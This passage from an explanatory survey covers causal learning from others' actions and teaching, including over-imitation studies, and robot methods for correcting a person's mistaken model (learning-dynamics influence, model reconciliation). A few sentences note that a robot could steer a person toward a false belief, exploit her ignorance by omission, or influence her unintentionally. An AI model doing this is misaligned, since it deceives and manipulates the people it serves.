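A second success would raise his belief in the button to 0.95. But one press in ten fails even when the button is the true cause. If the first press failed, his belief would fall to 0.03.

Before she presses the button, Ann can calculate how strongly Ben will believe, on average, that it works afterwards. She knows that it works, so she expects his belief to be 0.9 × 0.69 + 0.1 × 0.03, or about 0.63. Ben can do the same calculation. He thinks the lamp will light with probability 0.26, so he expects 0.26 × 0.69 + 0.74 × 0.03, or 0.20, which is the same as his current belief.

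They agree on what each outcome would do to Ben's belief and disagree only about how probable the outcomes are. Ben's answer had to come out at 0.20, because an agent who follows Bayes' rule can never expect evidence to move its belief in a particular direction on average:

$$\sum_E P(E)\,P(H\mid E)=P(H)$$

If he expected the press to raise his trust in the button, he would already have a reason to trust it more. The rule doesn't apply to Ann's expectations about his trust, because she weights the outcomes by her own probabilities. To plan a demonstration, she therefore needs Ben's causal model to predict how he will react to each outcome, and the true model to predict how often each outcome will happen. If she used his model for both, she would expect no demonstration to help him.

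Pulling the lever alone would work just as well. The lamp would stay dark nine times in ten, and when it did, Ben's belief in the button would also move to 0.69.

### The actor's choice as evidence

The first experiments on children's causal learning were much like this calculation. A child saw which blocks made a machine go and had to work out which others would. *Learning about Causes from People and about People as Causes* notes that these studies generally left out the child's social surroundings, although children do much of their causal learning among other people.

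Ben could learn much more from Ann's button press if he thought that she knew which control lit the lamp and wanted light. Suppose he thinks light is worth 5 to her. Under the last section's soft rule for choosing actions, she would press the button with probability 0.965 if she knew that it lit the lamp, and with probability 0.018 if she knew that the lever did. Seeing her reach for the button therefore raises his probability that it lights the lamp from 0.2 to 0.93, before he sees whether the lamp lights. That probability then rises to 0.99 if the lamp lights and falls only to 0.60 if it stays dark, because her choice is stronger evidence for the button than one failure is against it.

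Goodman, Baker and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Cause and Intent*, built a general model of this reasoning. The watcher sees the actions $A$ and the events $E$ that follow, and wants to infer the causal structure $S$ without knowing the actor's utility function $U$:

$$P(S,U\mid A,E)\propto P(E\mid A,S)\,P(A\mid S,U)\,P(S)\,P(U)$$

The first factor is the ordinary causal evidence, how well the structure predicts what happened. The second is the probability, under the same soft rule, that someone who wanted $U$ and believed $S$ would make the actor's choice. The last two are the watcher's priors. To get a belief about the structure alone, the watcher sums the results over everything the actor might want. The same $S$ appears in the first two factors, so the watcher assumes the actor's causal beliefs are true, which Goodman and colleagues call the knowledgeable agent assumption. Without the second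 factor, the model reduces to Ben's first calculation.

The two versions differ on cases like the lever and button operated together. Someone does A and B at once, and C follows. From the causal evidence alone, the watcher can't tell whether A causes C, B causes C, or C needs both. But each action takes effort, so a knowledgeable actor would not do both without a reason. With the numbers that Goodman and colleagues used, C is worth 6, each action subtracts 1, and a cause works 85% of the time. An actor who knows that A is enough expects 0.85 × 6 − 1 = 4.1 from A alone and 3.1 from doing both. An actor who knows that C needs both also expects 3.1 from doing both, but −1 from doing only one. An actor is therefore most likely to do both if they think both are necessary, so the watcher should conclude that both are. If Ben allowed for that possibility, Ann's double action would lead him to conclude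 wrongly that both are necessary, instead of leaving his beliefs unchanged.

To test the model, the researchers gave fifteen adults at MIT nine short stories about machines, living things and chemicals. In one, a co-worker at a plant nursery pours a yellow liquid and a blue liquid on dying flowers, which recover by evening. Participants divided $100 in bets among five explanations: only the yellow, only the blue, either one, both together, or neither. They bet the most on "both together". In a second version, the participant finds the liquids in the co-worker's supplies and pours them. Bets on "both together" fell significantly and were no longer clearly higher than bets on "either one". In another version, the co-worker drinks the yellow liquid while pouring the blue one on the flowers, and bets on "both together" fell again.

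Participants also rated how plausible each action was as a cause, and the ratings explained 43% of the variation in their bets on "both together". The effect was gradual, so people seemed to weigh the actor's choice against what they already knew about liquids and flowers. The sample was small, and some participants seem to have assumed they knew what they were doing even when they were supposed to be ignorant in the story.

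Goodman and colleagues cite work by Kushnir, Wellman and Gelman, who found that preschoolers also consider what an actor knows, learning more about causes from the deliberate actions of knowledgeable people than from those of ignorant ones. Infants may even take account of what an actor was free to do. *What's Special about Human Imitation* describes an experiment in which 14-month-olds watched a woman switch on a light panel with her forehead. When her hands were resting on the table, so that she presumably had a reason to use her head, the infants used their foreheads too. When she had wrapped herself in a cloth that covered her hands, and so had no choice, they used their hands.

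The inference goes wrong when the watcher misjudges what the actor is trying to do. Suppose Ann pulls the lever to show Ben that it does nothing, and the lamp stays dark. If Ben reads nothing into her choice, his belief that the button controls the lamp rises to 0.69. But if he thinks she knows the wiring and is trying to get light, he treats her choice as stronger evidence for the lever than the dark lamp is against it. His belief in the lever is then 0.96, so a sound demonstration has made him more wrong than before because he didn't realise that she was teaching.

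### When the actor is teaching

A teacher chooses actions for what they will lead the learner to believe, and a learner who knows this can draw conclusions from the choice. Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, call this pedagogical sampling and describe it with two equations. The teacher knows the true hypothesis $h$ and chooses data $d$, such as a demonstration, that will make the learner believe it:

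$$P_{\text{teacher}}(d\mid h)\propto \bigl(P_{\text{learner}}(h\mid d)\bigr)^{\alpha}$$

The learner applies Bayes' rule, with the teacher's way of choosing as the likelihood:

$$P_{\text{learner}}(h\mid d)=\frac{P_{\text{teacher}}(d\mid h)\,P(h)}{\sum_{h'}P_{\text{teacher}}(d\mid h')\,P(h')}$$

$\alpha$ sets how strongly the teacher favours the most helpful demonstrations. The teacher picks at random among true demonstrations when $\alpha$ is 0, and comes closer to always picking the most helpful one as $\alpha$ grows. Shafto and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1 throughout.

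Solving each equation requires the answer to the other. One way to solve them is to start with a teacher who picks at random, then alternate between the equations until the answers stop changing. Suppose a toy is equally likely to only squeak or to both squeak and light up, and the teacher can demonstrate only functions it has. If it has both, a random teacher shows the squeak alone half the time, so a child who sees only the squeak gives a probability of 0.67 to "it only squeaks". A teacher who foresees this knows that if the toy has both functions, showing the squeak alone would leave the child only one-third sure of the truth, while showing both would leave no doubt. She therefore shows the squeak alone only one time in four. A child who foresees her choice gives 0.80 to "it only squeaks". Further rounds give 0.86 and 0.89, and the probability keeps rising towards 1, so the child becomes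 nearly certain that the toy doesn't light up, even though no one has mentioned a light.

Shafto and colleagues claim only that people's judgments match the result of these rounds, not that people go through them mentally. They tested this for causal structures with 86 students and three systems of three variables. In the first system, two variables each caused the third. In the second, one variable caused another, which caused the third (a chain). In the last, one variable caused the other two (a common cause). Some students chose two interventions to show a learner who couldn't see the arrows marking what caused what. Their choices correlated with the model's predictions at 0.96, 0.94 and 0.97 for the three systems, though each system had only six possible pairs of interventions.

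As learners, students saw the results of two interventions and rated twelve possible structures. Often the results point to one structure, so it makes little difference whether a teacher chose the interventions. Ambiguous results are a better test of whether this matters. In one case, someone switches on the same variable twice and everything comes on both times, which fits both a common cause and a chain. But someone teaching a chain would have used the second turn to switch on the middle variable, to show that it affects only the last. Students who thought a teacher had chosen the interventions favoured the common cause, while students who thought someone was just exploring showed no significant preference.

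The model did less well when a cause unexpectedly failed or something came on by chance. Only the students who had first played the teacher drew the predicted conclusions, while those who were just told that a teacher had picked the examples did not. This suggests that learners may not always think through a teacher's options unless they have recently had to choose among them.

### What a lesson leaves out

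A helpful teacher who shows one function of an object implies that it has no others, and this implication can be false. In *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy*, Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011) gave 85 preschoolers at a science museum a toy made of coloured pipes. It squeaked when someone pulled out a yellow tube, and it also had a hidden light, a pad that played notes and a mirror that reversed the child's face. For one group, the experimenter said she would show them how the toy worked, then made it squeak. For a second group, she did the same but broke off immediately afterwards, saying she had forgotten to write something down. For a third, she claimed to have just found the toy and made it squeak as if by accident. A fourth group saw no demonstration. She then invited every child to play and find out how the toy worked.

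| What the child saw | Time playing | Kinds of action tried | Share of play on the squeaker | Other functions found (of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A complete lesson | 119 s | 4.00 | 68% | 0.72 |
| An interrupted lesson | 180 s | 5.30 | 53% | 1.30 |
| An apparent accident | 133 s | 5.90 | 38% | 1.20 |
| No demonstration | 206 s | 6.15 | – | 1.15 |

The children who got the complete lesson explored less and found less than the other groups combined, and all the differences were significant. The most informative comparison is with the children whose lesson was interrupted. They heard the same introduction from the same adult, so if the lesson had merely marked out the squeaker as the thing to play with, they should have kept to it too. But the adult was interrupted before she finished, so her silence about the light gave them no reason to think the squeaker was all the toy had.

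In a second experiment, with 64 preschoolers, some children only overheard the lesson. The model predicts that an overheard lesson should affect a listener as a direct lesson would if the pupil knows about as much as the listener, because the teacher would then have chosen the same demonstration for either of them. Children who overheard another child's lesson found an average of 0.75 other functions, close to the 0.50 found by children who were taught directly. Those who overheard the experimenter teaching their parent found 1.31, and those who saw her squeak the toy for her own amusement found 1.00. Bonawitz and colleagues acknowledge that children may have paid less attention when the pupil was their parent, although they learned the squeak equally well whether the pupil was their parent or another child.

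The researchers didn't ask the children in either experiment what they believed. The children may have thought that the toy had no other functions, or only that looking for more wasn't worth the trouble. In both cases, an accurate demonstration left them knowing less about the toy than they would have learned on their own. The researchers suggest that a teacher who knows only part of what there is to learn might let the learner explore first. They don't conclude that teaching is harmful, since a teacher who showed all four functions would have left little to discover.

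### Copying steps that do nothing

Children seem to conclude too much from the actions a demonstrator includes, just as Bonawitz and colleagues' pupils concluded too much from what their teacher left out.

Horner and Whiten (2005), in *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children*, showed a puzzle box to 12 young chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda and to 16 children aged three and four in Scotland. The demonstrator tapped a bolt on top of the box, removed it and pushed a stick into the hole beneath, where the stick only hit a barrier. She then opened a door at the front and used the stick to pull out a reward, which was food for the chimpanzees and a sticker for the children. One box was opaque. The other was clear, so that anyone watching could see that the stick in the top hole touched nothing useful. Each participant tried both boxes.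 The figures are the median share of stick insertions that went into the useless top hole:

| | Opaque box | Clear box |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees, opaque box first | 59% | 6% |
| Chimpanzees, clear box first | 8% | 0% |
| Children, opaque box first | 71% | 80% |
| Children, clear box first | 80% | 75% |

Chimpanzees copied the useless steps when the box was opaque and largely dropped them when it was clear. Those that started with the clear box mostly kept ignoring the top hole after switching to the opaque one. In follow-up tests, the chimpanzees usually chose a rake that would reach food over one that would miss it or hit a transparent barrier, so they knew enough to see that the top hole was useless. The children copied the useless steps with both boxes.

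Psychologists call this over-imitation, a name from Lyons, Young and Keil's *The hidden structure of overimitation* (2007). They argue that when a child sees an adult deliberately do something to an unfamiliar object, the child takes the action to be part of how the object works. Lyons, Damrosch and colleagues later called this automatic causal encoding and argued that it usually serves children well, since most of what adults do to objects with hidden workings has a purpose. On this reading, a child who taps the bolt has a false causal belief. On the social reading, the child knows the tap does nothing but copies it to fit in, please the adult or follow what looks like a convention.

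Watching a child copy can't separate these readings, just as watching Ben pull the lever couldn't show whether he wanted light or liked levers. Changing the child's goal can help. Lyons, Young and Keil first trained children aged three to five to identify unnecessary steps, such as stroking a jar with a feather before taking a toy out of it. The children still copied unnecessary steps on new objects, even when the adult told them to copy only the necessary ones. Lyons and colleagues report that time pressure did not reliably stop the copying either. A child who copied to please the adult should have stopped when told to, so this is the best evidence for a mistaken belief. It isn't conclusive, because a child may doubt that an adult who keeps performing a step really wants it left out.

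Goodman and colleagues accept the causal reading but see no need for a special encoding process. In their model, a reasonable watcher with weak prior knowledge would over-imitate after seeing a knowledgeable adult take the trouble to perform an extra step. They point out that Lyons and colleagues reversed the copying only by removing physical contact between the useless action and the part that held the prize. Goodman and colleagues think the belief that causes need contact is among people's strongest causal beliefs and can outweigh the adult's example. They suggest that chimpanzees copy less because they make less use of what the demonstrator knows. The opaque box doesn't settle that, since an animal that can't tell which step is necessary might also copy everything to be safe.

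The choice of tool also matters. In *Carry-over effects of tool functionality and previous unsuccessfulness increase overimitation in children*, Frick and colleagues found that children copied a useless step less often when the adult used a different tool to get the reward. When the adult uses one tool for both steps, children may wrongly conclude that both help to get the reward. Horner and Whiten used the same stick for both holes, which may have encouraged the children to copy.

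Several findings fit the social reading better. In Horner and Whiten's pilot study, children told the experimenter that they thought the game was about copying her, and they were keen to show how well they could do it. She therefore left the room during the main experiment and told the children to do whatever they thought necessary, but they still copied her. Horner and Whiten suggest that children may be more open than chimpanzees to cultural conventions. Even infants seem to see copying as a social signal. In *Infants are sensitive to the social signaling value of shared inefficient behaviors*, infants expected a character that had only watched others to approach an efficient agent over an inefficient one. When the character had copied both agents' routes, they expected it to approach the inefficient one. This result is about what infants expect of others, so it doesn't explain why older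 children copy.

Adults copy useless tool actions more faithfully than preschoolers do, according to *Is the Cultural Transmission of Irrelevant Tool Actions in Adult Humans*. This age difference is the greatest difficulty for a purely causal account of over-imitation. If over-imitation came from weak causal knowledge, it should fade as people learn more about how things work, and adults presumably understand sticks and barriers at least as well as preschoolers do.

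Social pressure doesn't fully explain the adults' copying either. Whiten, Allan and colleagues (2016), in *Social Learning in the Real-World*, disguised a puzzle box as a public exhibit at Edinburgh Zoo. An accomplice posing as a visitor used some unnecessary steps to get the reward, without appearing to demonstrate them to anyone. Most of the children and adults who watched then copied every unnecessary step, although they didn't know they were in an experiment and nobody was pressing them to copy. They might have been following a convention out of habit, or copying everything because it took little effort and saved them from working out how the box worked.

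Each reading may be right for different objects and ages. *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children* points out that children don't necessarily understand an object just because it is transparent, and that the causal explanations came from studies with mechanically complex objects. Children can misunderstand how such objects work. When the object is simple and familiar, or the person copying is an adult, a modeller has much less reason to infer a false causal belief from a copied step.

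## How can an agent correct another's mistaken causal model?

If Ann presses the button whenever Ben pulls the lever, he gets light only while she is there. To correct Ben's mistake, Ann can arrange for him to see something that changes his mind, or she can tell him what he has wrong. Roboticists have developed methods for both.

### Treating a belief as something that moves

Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, studied people who steer an unfamiliar robot. A newcomer may expect a robot arm to respond at once, find that it lags, and revise her idea of it. She would learn this on her own in time, but the robot partly controls the movements she learns from, so it can choose ones that teach her faster.

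A robot usually plans over physical states $x$, such as the position of its gripper. Tian and colleagues add a list of numbers, $\theta_H$, for what the person currently believes, such as how strongly the arm responds to a command. The planning state becomes the pair $(x,\theta_H)$, and each robot action can now move the arm and change her mind. Her beliefs change according to a learning rule $f_L$:

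$$\theta_H^{t+1}=f_L\bigl(\theta_H^0,\;x^{0:t+1},\;u_H^{0:t}\bigr)$$

Her next belief depends on her initial belief, every state she has seen (including the newest) and every command $u_H$ she has given.

Nobody knows what $f_L$ is for real people. They might follow Bayes' rule, correct their errors a little at a time, or ignore errors that are too small to notice. Tian and colleagues leave the question open and fit a neural network to recordings of people using a robot for the first time, while they are still learning. The method resembles the one for inferring a fixed internal model, except that the belief moves during the recording. It chooses the network's weights $\phi$ and the starting belief $\theta_H^0$ to maximise

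$$\sum_{\text{recordings}}\;\sum_{t}\log P\bigl(u_H^t\mid x^t;\theta_H^t\bigr)$$

on condition that $\theta_H$ changes from step to step as the network dictates. $P$ is the same kind of soft rule as before, and everything the network learns about her beliefs depends on it, because the recordings contain only states and commands.

In general, no computer can solve this problem in a reasonable time. A person whose belief changes at every step also has a new best policy at every step, and finding each policy is a reinforcement learning problem. If she gives ten commands a second, a one-minute recording contains 600 such problems, and the algorithm has to solve them all again for each learning rule it tries. It also has to calculate how a small change in her belief would change her policy, in order to adjust the weights in the right direction.

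Tian and colleagues get round this with a linear-quadratic approximation. They assume that the person thinks the next state is a linear function of the present state and her command, $x^{t+1}=Ax^t+Bu_H^t$, and that she wants to keep down a quadratic cost, $x^\top Qx+u_H^\top Ru_H$, for being away from her goal and for effort. Control theory gives her best command directly:

$$u_H^*=-Kx,\qquad K=(R+B^\top PB)^{-1}B^\top PA$$

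Here $P$ solves the Riccati equation, a standard equation that involves only $A$, $B$, $Q$ and $R$. A formula therefore replaces each of the 600 learning problems, and the algorithm can differentiate that formula. For example, in one dimension with $A$, $Q$ and $R$ all equal to 1, someone who knows that the arm's responsiveness $B$ is 0.4 gives a command of 0.82 times the remaining distance. Someone who thinks $B$ is 0.8 gives a command of only 0.68 times the distance and falls short.

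The approximation limits which beliefs the robot can represent. It excludes Ben's belief about the lamp, because a lamp that is either on or off does not respond in proportion to anything. It also excludes the belief that an arm sticks in one corner of the table. The network for $f_L$ is not linear, however, so it can still learn irregular changes in belief from the data.

### When exaggeration pays

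The robot blends its own command $u_R$ with the person's, and in all the experiments each counted for half of the executed command $u$. When its task is to teach, its reward at each step is

$$r_R=-\lVert\theta_H-\theta^*\rVert^2-\lVert u-u_H\rVert^2$$

where $\theta^*$ is the true value of whatever she is learning about. The first term penalises her error and the second penalises interference, meaning any difference between what she commanded and what the arm did.

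Suppose a robot arm drifts sideways by 1 unit per step and a newcomer thinks that it doesn't drift at all. At each step she moves her estimate halfway towards the drift she has just seen. If the robot doesn't interfere, her estimates after the first three steps are 0.50, 0.75 and 0.88. With the reward above, summed over all later steps, the robot's best policy is to exaggerate the drift by about 24% of her remaining error. Its additions shrink as she learns, from 0.24 to 0.09 to 0.03, and her estimates become 0.62, 0.85 and 0.94.

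Exaggeration works here only because the person attributes all the drift to the arm itself. If she knew what the robot had added, she would subtract it and learn no faster than before. Tian and colleagues assume that she reacts to the current state without considering what the robot might do or why, and that she believes it contributes nothing. Unlike the pupils in the last section, she mistakes a chosen example for an ordinary one. A robot could use the same planning to teach her a false value in place of $\theta^*$.

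### Simulated learners and a real arm

Tian and colleagues first tested the method on simulated people, whose learning rules they knew. One kind of learner adjusted its belief a little after every observation, and another adjusted its belief only when the change would be large enough. The learners controlled either a lander that had to stay upright or an arm with a faulty motor that lagged in one direction. Tian and colleagues fitted the network to 50 recordings in each setting. As its predictions of the learners' actions improved, so did its predictions of their beliefs. This needed checking because a network might predict the actions well while getting the beliefs wrong.

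A robot that planned with the fitted network corrected the learners' beliefs much faster than they learned alone or with random disturbances, and about as fast as a robot that knew the true learning rule. It also stopped intervening once a learner's belief was good enough, except with the learner who ignored small errors. That learner never quite finished learning about the arm, so the robot kept pushing.

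In the human study, participants steered a real robot arm by pointing an index finger at a webcam. They had to move the gripper around four goals that formed a diamond on a table, while software made the arm drift in one of two directions. Twelve people supplied the recordings used to fit the network. Ten others took the test. Each used one drift with teaching and the other without it, in varying order, for three rounds of about a minute.

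Participants gave commands closer to the best possible ones when the robot taught them (F(1,19) = 12.943, p = 0.001). As in the example above, the teaching robot exaggerated the drift at first, which took the gripper further off course. Afterwards, participants kept closer to the diamond than they did at the same stage without teaching.

Tian and colleagues measured the quality of participants' actions because they had no access to what participants believed. But a participant can give good commands without an accurate model of the arm. The best commands push against the drift, so someone who sees a large drift and pushes back harder will score well, whatever she thinks the arm will do next. A round after the teaching, with the same drift but without the robot's help, would have better tested whether participants had learned something lasting, but the paper reports no such round.

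Teaching had no significant effect on whether participants thought they had improved (p = 0.689) or thought they understood the arm's physical properties (p = 0.299). The researchers suggest that a minute was too short for people to notice a difference. The *Lunar Lander* players had said that they understood the physics better with a system that compensated for their mistakes. Together, the two studies give little reason to measure people's understanding by asking them how well they understand.

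All the participants had technical backgrounds, and the network describes an average learner, so it may fit an unusual one badly. As with the methods for inferring a fixed model, a robot using the network can also attribute a false belief to someone who merely plans badly. Tian and colleagues point out that the robot might then influence that person in ways nobody intended.

### Influence without beliefs

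A robot can change what people do without representing what they believe. In 2020 Annie Xie and colleagues introduced LILI, short for learning and influencing latent intent. As Tian and colleagues describe this family of methods, the robot learns a compact code for its partner's policy and how that code changes from one interaction to the next. It then acts to bring about policies that suit it. In the lamp room, such a robot could learn that when it presses the button on Monday, Ben presses it on Tuesday. The robot would act the same whether Ben now believes the button works or is just copying.

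LOLA, or learning with opponent-learning awareness, comes from work on games that Jakob Foerster and colleagues published in 2018. Each player has a policy with adjustable parameters, $w_1$ and $w_2$, and learns by small steps that raise its own expected reward, $V_1$ or $V_2$. An ordinary learner treats the other's policy as fixed. A LOLA learner allows for the step the other is about to take, and so tries to raise

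$$V_1\bigl(w_1,\;w_2+\eta\,\nabla_{w_2}V_2(w_1,w_2)\bigr)$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the step. It can therefore choose behaviour that makes cooperation the profitable thing for the other to learn. This is influence over learning, as in Tian and colleagues' work, but what changes is a policy, and no part of the calculation stands for what the other player thinks causes what.

A code for someone's policy is enough for many purposes, and it avoids the risk of listing the wrong candidate beliefs. But it doesn't allow for teaching in the sense of this section. Tian and colleagues' reward includes the distance between the person's belief and the truth, and there is no true value to compare a policy code with.

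### Correcting by telling

One successful press of the button raised Ben's belief that the button is the cause from 0.2 to 0.69. Suppose instead that Ann tells him it is the cause, and that he thinks she is right about such things 95% of the time. His belief rises to 0.2 × 0.95 divided by (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.05), or 0.83. A sentence can change a belief more than a demonstration does if the listener trusts the speaker. It can also convey things that would take many demonstrations to show, though Ann still has to decide what to say.

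*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) treats choosing what to correct as a search problem. A robot has a plan that looks foolish to a person because she has a different model of what the robot can do. The robot searches for changes to her model that would make the plan look sensible. Earlier systems explained such plans in terms of the robot's own model, which helps only a listener who shares it.

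A model in this setting lists the starting facts, the goal, and the available actions. Each action has a cost, effects, and preconditions that must hold before the robot can do it. A mistake about preconditions or effects is like Ben's, and a mistake about the starting facts is like Sally's. The robot's model is $\mathcal M^R$. The human's model, $\mathcal M^H$, is what she believes the robot's model to be, so watching her do her own chores would not reveal it.

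Write $C(\pi,\mathcal M)$ for the cost of plan $\pi$ in model $\mathcal M$, counting a plan that fails as infinitely costly, and $C^*_{\mathcal M}$ for the cost of the cheapest plan. The robot's plan $\pi^*$ is optimal in its own model. An explanation is a set of changes that turns $\mathcal M^H$ into some $\widehat{\mathcal M}$, where every change brings her model into line with the robot's on one point. It is complete if

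$$C(\pi^*,\widehat{\mathcal M})=C^*_{\widehat{\mathcal M}}$$

so that she can no longer think of a better plan. A minimally complete explanation is a complete one with as few changes as possible.

Chakraborti and colleagues use the example of Fetch, a one-armed wheeled robot that has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it drives, or it may topple over. Its task is to carry a block to another place. Tucking the arm also lowers the torso, so Fetch plans to pick up the block, tuck, drive and put down the block. If every action costs 1, the plan costs 4. The person doesn't know what Fetch has to do before driving or that tucking lowers the torso. They expect it to pick up the block, drive and put it down, at a cost of 3, so tucking looks like a waste of time to them.

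Her model differs from the robot's on three points: driving requires a tucked arm, driving requires a lowered torso, and tucking lowers the torso. The robot could tell her any combination of them.

| What the robot tells her | Cost of the best plan she can see | The robot's plan in her eyes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | Works, but costs 4 |
| Driving requires a tucked arm | 4 | Optimal |
| Driving requires a lowered torso | 4 | Fails |
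| Tucking lowers the torso | 3 | Works, but costs 4 |
| Both requirements for driving | 5 | Fails |
| Tucked arm required, and tucking lowers the torso | 4 | Optimal |
| Lowered torso required, and tucking lowers the torso | 4 | Optimal, tied with another plan |
| All three | 4 | Optimal |

The minimally complete explanation is that driving requires a tucked arm. Correcting this one precondition makes the robot's plan optimal in her model, although she is still wrong about two other things. Some true statements make matters worse. If she hears only that driving requires a lowered torso, she will conclude that the robot's plan cannot work, because she doesn't know that tucking the arm lowers the torso.

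The agreement is also fragile. If she later learns that driving requires a lowered torso, she will think that the robot has to tuck and then crouch, and its plan will look wrong again even though her model is now closer to the truth. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, therefore also define a minimally monotonic explanation, the smallest one that stays valid whatever other true facts she learns about the robot. In the Fetch example, either of the two-change explanations marked optimal in the table qualifies.

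The choice between these two explanations matters if she ever drives the robot herself. If she has heard only that driving requires a lowered torso, and that tucking the arm lowers it, she will think she can lower the torso directly and drive off with the arm outstretched, which is the accident the explanation should have prevented. If she knows that driving requires a tucked arm, she will tuck it, and the torso will come down whether she expects it or not. The definitions guarantee only that she will accept the robot's plan, not that her own plans will work. People also don't treat equally short explanations as interchangeable. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) cites work in which users valued some theoretically equivalent changes more than others.

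### Searching for the smallest change

To find a minimally complete explanation, the algorithm starts from the person's model and tries each change alone, then every pair, and so on. For each altered model, it computes the best plan and checks whether the robot's plan is equally good. Because it tries smaller sets of changes first, the first set that works is the smallest. In the Fetch example, it could stop after the first change it tried. To find a monotonic explanation, the algorithm instead starts from the robot's model and puts back as many of the person's errors as it can without ever making the robot's plan look worse than another. The robot then explains the errors that the algorithm could not put back.

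The number of candidate models doubles with each additional difference, from 8 with three differences to more than a million with twenty, and checking each one means solving a planning problem. The algorithm saves time by first trying changes to actions in the robot's plan or in the plan the person would expect, because a change that affects neither plan cannot alter which of the two looks better. Sreedharan and colleagues also describe a quicker approximation. It checks only whether the robot's plan would work in the altered model, whether that plan has become better or the expected plan has failed, and whether every step contributes to a later one. An explanation that passes these checks may still leave the person with a better alternative in mind.

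A robot may not need to give a complete explanation. *Online Explanation Generation for Human-Robot Teaming* (2019) defines an explanation as a set of changes to the person's model that narrows the gap in cost between the robot's plan and the plan the person expects. If the person names the alternative she had in mind, the robot only needs to show that its own plan is no worse than that alternative.

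### Do people accept such explanations?

In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) tested the idea with a mock search and rescue mission. A robot inside a damaged building knew which corridors rubble had blocked, while its human commander had an old map.

In one study, participants played the robot and marked up the commander's map to convince the commander that a plan was correct and optimal. Each participant explained 12 plans. Twelve participants had no other instructions, and most of their explanations gave every difference between the maps. Another 10 had to use as little information as they could, and most of their explanations were minimally complete. People can evidently produce such explanations when they have a reason to be brief. Some participants also used other kinds of arguments, such as comparing the plan's cost with that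 of a particular alternative.

In the other study, 27 participants played the commander in a game with 12 maps. The robot proposed a route, and the player had to judge whether it was optimal or merely workable. Players gained 50 points for a right answer, lost 20 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for asking for an explanation. Those who asked usually judged the route correctly. On some maps, some players got an explanation that showed only that the route would work, and they mostly recognised this too, so they were not simply calling every explained route optimal. Most players found the explanations helpful, and a majority strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown.

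A robot can avoid explaining by doing what the person expects, and the second study also shows what this costs:

| The robot's route | Changes it had to explain | Cost of the route |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal in its own model | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| A compromise | 1 | 8.5 |
| Optimal in the player's model | None | 16 |

Players asked for an explanation about a third of the time even when the route was already optimal on their own map, partly because of the scoring. If an explanation settles the question, asking gives a higher expected score to anyone who is less than 93% sure of the answer. The researchers had also threatened a 400-point penalty for approving an impossible route. But the theory assumes that people can find the best plan in their own model as well as a planner can, and such people would have had no reason to ask.

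The maps differed only in which paths were open, so the players were correcting beliefs like Sally's about where the rubble was, not beliefs about what an action requires or does. The algorithm treats both kinds of change alike, but people might not, because a blocked corridor is easy to picture on a map, while a new precondition changes what will happen in every later plan. The study supports model reconciliation as a way to explain routes, but the experiments didn't test whether this method also corrects causal beliefs.

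### When the person's model is unknown

Both studies also gave the explainer the other party's map. A real robot seldom has that map, and it can respond to its absence in several ways.

An agent can choose an explanation that works for every model the other might have. In an example from Sreedharan and colleagues, a robot is unsure about four points in its human commander's model, including whether she knows that clearing rubble requires an arm, so her model could be any of 16. Testing an explanation against all of them would be slow, but the robot only needs to test two. In the most permissive model, every doubtful precondition is absent and every doubtful helpful effect is present. The strictest model is the reverse. If the robot's plan works in the strictest model, it works in all of them, and if no plan is more efficient in the most permissive model, none is more efficient in any of them.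 However, the robot may tell the commander things she already knows. It can avoid this by asking her questions first, and if she already knows that a certain path has collapsed, it may not have to explain anything. Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge that questions chosen to exploit what she doesn't know could count as lying by omission.

The robot can also learn her model from her objections. In an example from *On Model Reconciliation* (Ho and Tran, 2022), block A stands on block B, and the goal is to have B on A. The robot proposes to lift A off B, put it down, pick up B and stack it on A. The person replies that stacking B on A is enough. The robot infers from this what she is missing and answers that it can only stack a block it is holding. She then suggests picking up B and stacking it. The robot answers that it can only pick up a block with nothing on top, and she agrees to the original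 plan.

She still has a false belief about lifting one block off another, but it doesn't affect this task, so neither of them discovers it. A later task with three blocks can reveal it, because she will propose a plan that depends on it. Ho and Tran's method requires both parties to tell the truth, use the same vocabulary and understand each other perfectly. The person must also be able to state her best plan or say which step would fail, which is demanding for someone who only wants the robot to do the task.

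Sreedharan and colleagues also describe a method that doesn't require the user's model. The robot shows plans to many people, gives them various facts about itself and asks which steps make sense to them. It then trains a classifier on their answers and uses it to look for the set of facts that takes the least effort to convey and should make every step make sense. The method relies on new users resembling the earlier ones. The robot also chooses facts to make the plan seem sensible, and a plan can seem sensible to people who still hold the belief that made it look odd.

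Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, use a language model to work out the disagreement from a single question. Their robot is an arm on a wheelchair for people with severe motor impairments. A user might ask why it can't pour from the thermos. The system looks for the answer in a fixed order:

1. Does the robot know this kind of object at all?
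2. Can it in fact do what the user asked about?
3. Has it located the object in the present scene?
4. Is a precondition unmet, such as having to grasp the thermos first? If not, the system concludes that nobody has trained the robot to do the action.

The language model matches the user's words to the robot's internal names, such as "greenish cup" to an entry for a green mug. It infers only the point on which the user's question suggests that she and the robot differ, and never builds a full model of her.

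Besch and colleagues tested the system on 40 recorded situations, three times each. It explained missing objects correctly every time and unmet preconditions 78.8% of the time. Many of the errors came from odd internal names, such as a kitchen cabinet listed under its IKEA product name. Adding a short dictionary of these names raised the accuracy for unmet preconditions to 92.4%. A model that had the camera image but no access to the robot's models did considerably worse. One of the researchers and the language model itself graded the answers, and their grades agreed closely. The tests measured whether the explanations were correct but involved no users, so there is no evidence yet that the explanations change anyone's beliefs.

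### Who is right?

In Chakraborti and colleagues' method, every change moves the person's model towards the robot's. This is reasonable for Fetch, since the manufacturer knows what makes it topple, and in the damaged building, where the robot has seen the corridors and the commander has not. But if the robot's model were wrong, the same search would find the shortest way to lead the commander to the same error. Chakraborti and colleagues mention that she might correct the robot, but their method doesn't cover this.

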